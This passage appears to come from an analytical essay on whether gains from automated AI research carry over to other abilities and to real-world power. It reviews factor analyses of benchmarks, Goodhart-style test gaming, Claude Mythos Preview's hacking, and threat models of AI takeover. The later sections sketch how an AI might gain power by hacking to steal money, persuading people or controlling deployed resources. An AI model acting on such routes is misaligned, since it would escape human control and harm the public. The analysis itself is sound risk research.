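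A laboratory could avoid the problem by giving the same research project to teams with last year's AI systems and teams with this year's, and comparing how long they take to reach the same result. If teams with the old systems take 100 days and teams with the new ones take 50, the new systems double the speed of work on that project, whichever scale of intelligence is used. The speedup would still depend on the project, since a system that halves the time needed to write training code may save almost none of the time needed to decide what to train.

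## Whether gains in AI research carry over to other capabilities and to power

A laboratory could make AI research a hundred times as fast and change very little outside the laboratory. Many of the capacities people care about do not amplify themselves, so they will grow explosively only if they increase along with a capacity that does. Chalmers finds this more plausible for some capacities, such as the ability to do science, than for others, such as the ability to be happy.

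### Having an ability and building a system that has it

AI systems that do AI research may not need these other abilities themselves. Chalmers suggests that G, the self-amplifying capability, may correlate more closely with the ability to build systems that have H, the capability people care about, than with H itself. For example, a system that is very good at machine learning but very bad at diplomacy might still be able to train another system to be good at diplomacy.

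This makes carry-over more likely but adds some conditions. If G and H rise together in one machine, H needs no separate work. If one machine has to build H into another, somebody has to want that and pay for the computing power, and the builder needs a way to tell whether it has succeeded. A chess program can be scored by the results of its games, but it is much less obvious how to score a diplomat. Chalmers calls the extent of the correlation an open question, and only suspects that enough abilities will rise together to make an explosion interesting.

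### The general factor in people

The most familiar evidence that different abilities go together comes from people. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists summarise these correlations with factor analysis, a method for finding a few unobserved factors that could account for them. The largest is the general factor, *g*, which accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's scores. Researchers have found a similar factor in dogs, orangutans and deer.

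Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that *g* also predicts educational attainment and job performance, and that different sets of tests yield almost the same *g*. But he separates psychometric *g*, a statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would cause the pattern. Someone can therefore accept that the pattern exists while denying that a single capacity causes it.

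Chalmers cites the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who argued in 2007 that *g* is a statistical artefact. Factor analysis finds a general factor in any set of tests whose scores all correlate positively, whatever makes them correlate. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed a model in which this happens without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests then share about 250 abilities, half of what each uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5, much as real scores do. A single factor would seem to account for about half of the variation in scores.

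How much an improvement in one task carries over to another depends more on what the tasks have in common than on whether *g* is real. In Thomson's model, someone who improved all 500 abilities behind one test would also improve about half of those behind any other. If programming and persuasion shared only 50 of the 500 abilities behind each, improving programming would give persuasion about a tenth of the benefit.

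### Factor analyses of AI models

Researchers have used the same methods on AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 language models from a public website, kept 591 after removing near-copies, and compared their scores on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Every correlation between tests was positive, averaging 0.73, well above the human figure.

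Several other analyses also found one dominant dimension. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. Krakauer used it too, as did Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, on benchmarks created since 2023. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result from factor analysis. But Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, concluded that language models' abilities are "not monolithic". They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, predicting text and reasoning.

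| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of the variation in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | first component: nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | general factor: 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | general factor: 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | first component: 90% |

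Epoch AI's first component captured about half of the variation, the lowest share among the analyses that found a single dominant dimension. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the methods differ and the result depends on which models and tests the researchers include. The *ADELE technical blog* treats the disagreement over whether there is one factor or three as a sign that the tests do not yet cover enough of what matters. Ilić and Gignac make a similar point about their own work, which did not test spatial ability. Hardly any of the tests in these analyses resemble persuading a crowd or planning a campaign, so the analyses can't show whether those abilities belong to the same cluster.

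The models also differ enormously in size and age. Among children, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, though bigger feet don't help them read. Epoch AI warns that something similar happens with benchmarks. It found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds. But if the models range from 2019 to 2025, they will rank in much the same order on almost any two benchmarks.

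Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to remove the effect of model size. Across 4,395 models and 19 tasks, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted what size alone would predict. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but much of it remains unexplained.

Kearns also argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. In Kearns's preferred model, which takes account of size, two large factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But this model also rescales the scores, and a version that rescaled them without using information about size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The rescaling, not the correction for size, therefore seems to have broken up the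 dominant factor. Whether a study finds one general ability in AI or two can thus depend on how researchers scale the scores.

### Why the correlations may not last

Even a perfect correlation between two abilities might not mean that improving one improves the other. Suppose a company uses separate teams and data to add ten points to its model's programming score and ten to its persuasion score every year. The two scores will correlate perfectly. If the company then moves everyone to programming, persuasion will stop improving. An intelligence explosion could involve a similar shift toward AI research, since that is the work the systems would speed up.

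Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers who raise it improve everything. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and the scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things. Self-improvement would carry over widely in the deep world, but in the contingent world developers would still have to invest in each ability separately.

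The scores are weak evidence for the contingent world. After the general dimension, Epoch AI found a weaker one that mostly separates Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's. Models at Claude's end are good at carrying out tasks on a computer and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. However, this dimension was only borderline significant, and the pattern may be changing. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that two recent models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, score within one point of their general level in mathematics. This could be because coding skill eventually helped with mathematics or because Anthropic began to work on mathematics directly, and the scores fit both explanations.

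The same training may improve one ability and harm another. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). This evidence is suggestive at best, because the analysis covered only 29 models and fit the data poorly.

Krakauer reports that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when companies had begun releasing reasoning models. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. With four models, the first component must account for at least a third of the variation even if the abilities are unrelated. Still, we would expect a weaker general factor if developers had moved from training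 on all kinds of text towards training on particular skills.

Ruan and colleagues provide the best evidence that gains do carry over to other capabilities. They used weaker models' scores on simple benchmarks to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. Programming ability contributed most to the predictions, so it seems to correlate with at least one much broader ability. They also found that, within a family of similar models, the general dimension of ability rises steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

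Whether gains in AI research carry over to other abilities may therefore depend on what the automated researchers improve. If they make pretraining on general text more effective, many abilities will probably rise together, much as they have when companies used more computing power. If they mainly write better programming problems for models to train on, the gains could be much narrower.

### Training on checkable answers

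Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and a grader rewards the successful attempts, has become a large part of AI training. It works best when a computer can do the grading, because a computer can run a program or check a sum millions of times a day, but no computer can reliably grade a peace proposal. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. That fits the tests on Epoch AI's own work, where models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement.

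Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, builds this into an argument that automating AI research will not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects that AI improving itself in an isolated data centre would get better and better at its tests and only appear to approach superintelligence. The argument has four steps:

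1. AI systems get good at what they have a chance to practise. Reed cites a company whose engineers each spend about a week building a practice environment to fix a single weakness in a leading model.
2. For most tasks, AI companies have no records to practise on. The internet holds an enormous amount of code, and code is the task itself. For starting a company or negotiating with an armed group, it holds mostly commentary and advice.
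3. Learning more from less data would not help, because for many tasks the relevant data does not exist at all.
4. Simulation can't fill the gap. The simulator would have to know in advance how customers, voters or enemies would react, and often nobody knows that until they do.

Reed concludes that AI will have to learn most skills by working in the real economy, which takes time and is hard to do in secret.

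The claim about commentary is persuasive. Reed's example is that Claude can write fluent strategic advice about the card game Dominion without playing it very well. A model that learns to predict what people write about a task learns what good advice looks like, which can be quite different from advice that works. Automatic grading doesn't always solve this, even for code. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing real software.

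Research on human experts supports the emphasis on feedback. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews a study that sorted professions by whether experience makes people good at them. Weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters become experts, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts mostly do not. A forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but an intelligence analyst may never learn whether an assessment was right. If talented people with decades of experience can't learn a task without feedback, a faster learner may not manage it either.

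Reed's first step is weaker than it looks because AI might take over the building of practice environments. At a week per environment, one engineer would need about 19 years to build environments for 1,000 skills. If an AI system could build one in an hour, 100 such systems would finish in ten hours. This is an example of what Chalmers suggests, since the systems wouldn't need to have the 1,000 skills themselves. The approach works only where a good environment can be built without new information from outside, so the argument again depends on feedback.

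AI companies can also learn from how the public uses the models they already sell. Reed considers whether automated researchers might invent such a good method for learning on the job that their systems would master unfamiliar tasks soon after leaving the data centre. Reed replies that nobody could tell which learning method was best without testing it on a varied set of real problems. That is a reason to expect the best method to take longer to find, but a method developed on games, code and scientific problems might still work fairly well on other tasks, just as many people learn to fly aircraft in a few months although humans did not evolve to do it.

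Reed's argument is therefore stronger against a sudden explosion in every ability than against carry-over in general. Reed doesn't think superintelligence is impossible. The argument also gives little reassurance about dangerous abilities whose results a computer can check.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Hacking is one of those abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered so good at hacking that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes Mythos as a general-purpose language model and reports that it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Hacking should benefit more than most abilities from progress in AI research, because hacking and AI research both consist largely of reading and writing code, and because it is easy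 to check whether an attack on a test machine worked.

Even here the gains were uneven. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program's owner doesn't want. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence in June 2026. It found that the model was much better at writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not establish how much better it was at finding flaws in practice. Reports of new flaws had risen sharply, but so had spending on the search. If people spend ten times as much and find ten times as many flaws, the new model may be no better at searching than the old one.

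The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on self-contained hacking challenges and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could do meaningful damage to well-defended systems. Unlike a vulnerable test network, a bank has staff who watch for intruders and shut them out.

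In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that the model's hacking had crossed a frightening threshold and that its other abilities probably had not, though he admitted some uncertainty. The evidence for carry-over is thus good for writing exploits and weaker for abilities less related to code. Part of this difference may be due to some abilities being easier to test. No benchmark for political manipulation gives as clear a result as a program crashing, so a large gain there might go unnoticed for longer.

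The episode also shows that a model's abilities don't determine their effects on their own. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its release. That doesn't mean the ability is harmless, because damage also depends on who uses a model, what they want to attack and how well the defenders have prepared.

### From capability to power

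The hypothesis that Thorstad criticises ends with artificial agents powerful enough to make humanity extinct, impotent or irrelevant at will. No test score can establish that an agent has such power. Accounts of how AI could gain it rely mainly on hacking, weapons research, persuasion and strategy. Bostrom's list of superpowers covers all four if we count weapons as technology. The table gives a rough judgement of how readily each might follow from progress in AI research.

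| Ability | Overlap with AI research | Time to learn whether an attempt worked | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | large | seconds to days | access to the target |
| Weapons research | some, in planning and analysing experiments | weeks to years | laboratories and materials |
| Persuasion | small | minutes for a conversation, months for a campaign | an audience that will listen |
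| Strategy | uncertain | often years, in situations that rarely repeat | people or machines to carry out the plan |

Explosive gains in AI research would probably carry over to hacking first. The effect on strategy is the hardest to judge, because strategy depends on predicting what other people will do. Sotala cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of people who simply read newspapers. If the future is that unpredictable, a superhuman strategist might have only a small advantage over a competent human one.

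But humans may still be well short of the limit of prediction. In a later forecasting contest that Tetlock helped to run, the best amateurs, or "superforecasters", beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead. Most superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects. Sotala concludes that limits to prediction are real but don't rule out AI becoming a major or even dominant actor within days or weeks. This is a modest conclusion, because it doesn't show that such a rapid rise is likely.

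Carrying out plans is another obstacle besides prediction. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using things like tools and technology. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, but techne has improved enormously. A doctor today can cure infections that killed the patients of equally clever doctors in 1800, because other people discovered antibiotics and built factories to make them.

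On this view, a machine more intelligent than any person would not automatically be more powerful than people, since its rivals would be organisations with laboratories, money and armies. Jebari and Lundborg add that techne varies more between people than intelligence does. A machine would therefore pass the least capable people long before it passed the most capable, so they expect a prolonged transition rather than an explosive one. They conclude that human organisations could keep AI under control.

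A wide range between the least and most capable humans does not imply a slow transition, because the time a machine takes to cross that range also depends on how fast it improves. An intelligence explosion is a claim about how fast that improvement would be. Even if the most capable humans had 1,000 times as much techne as the least capable, a machine that doubled its techne every month would cross the range in ten months.

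The best reply to the objection is that much of techne is knowledge, which is easy to copy. AI systems train on a large part of what people have written down, so they start with much of humanity's technique. Techne also grew because people had new ideas, tested them and passed them on. If millions of copies of an AI could do that work, as GovAI suggests, they might add to techne much faster than people have. An intelligent enough system could also use some of its abilities to acquire resources, for instance by stealing money through hacking or persuading people to work for it.

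This reply works for techniques that can be written down. It is weaker for skills that people learn by doing and never record, and weaker still for physical resources. Making computer chips takes a factory as well as knowledge, and the factory takes years to build. An AI system could use force only through machines or people. So the objection gives a good reason to expect power to lag behind capability, and the lag could be long wherever progress requires new buildings, experiments or supply chains.

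People may shorten the lag, though, by giving AI systems control of existing resources. If a company lets AI run its warehouses, or an army lets AI direct its drones, the system doesn't have to build its own. Reed's argument makes this more worrying, because if AI can master most skills only by working throughout the economy, it will become broadly capable only after people have deployed it widely. By then it could already have access to many of the resources that Jebari and Lundborg think would keep organisations in charge.

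AI could contribute to a catastrophe without gaining power of its own. A government that already has laboratories and an army could use AI for the missing expertise, and the techne objection hardly applies to that case. For this kind of misuse, an explosion in AI research might have to carry over to only one dangerous ability. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, made this point about Mythos in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, arguing that it doesn't matter whether the model counts as artificial general intelligence, because AI can cause harm without it. An AI takeover would probably require several dangerous abilities, along with the means to act on them.
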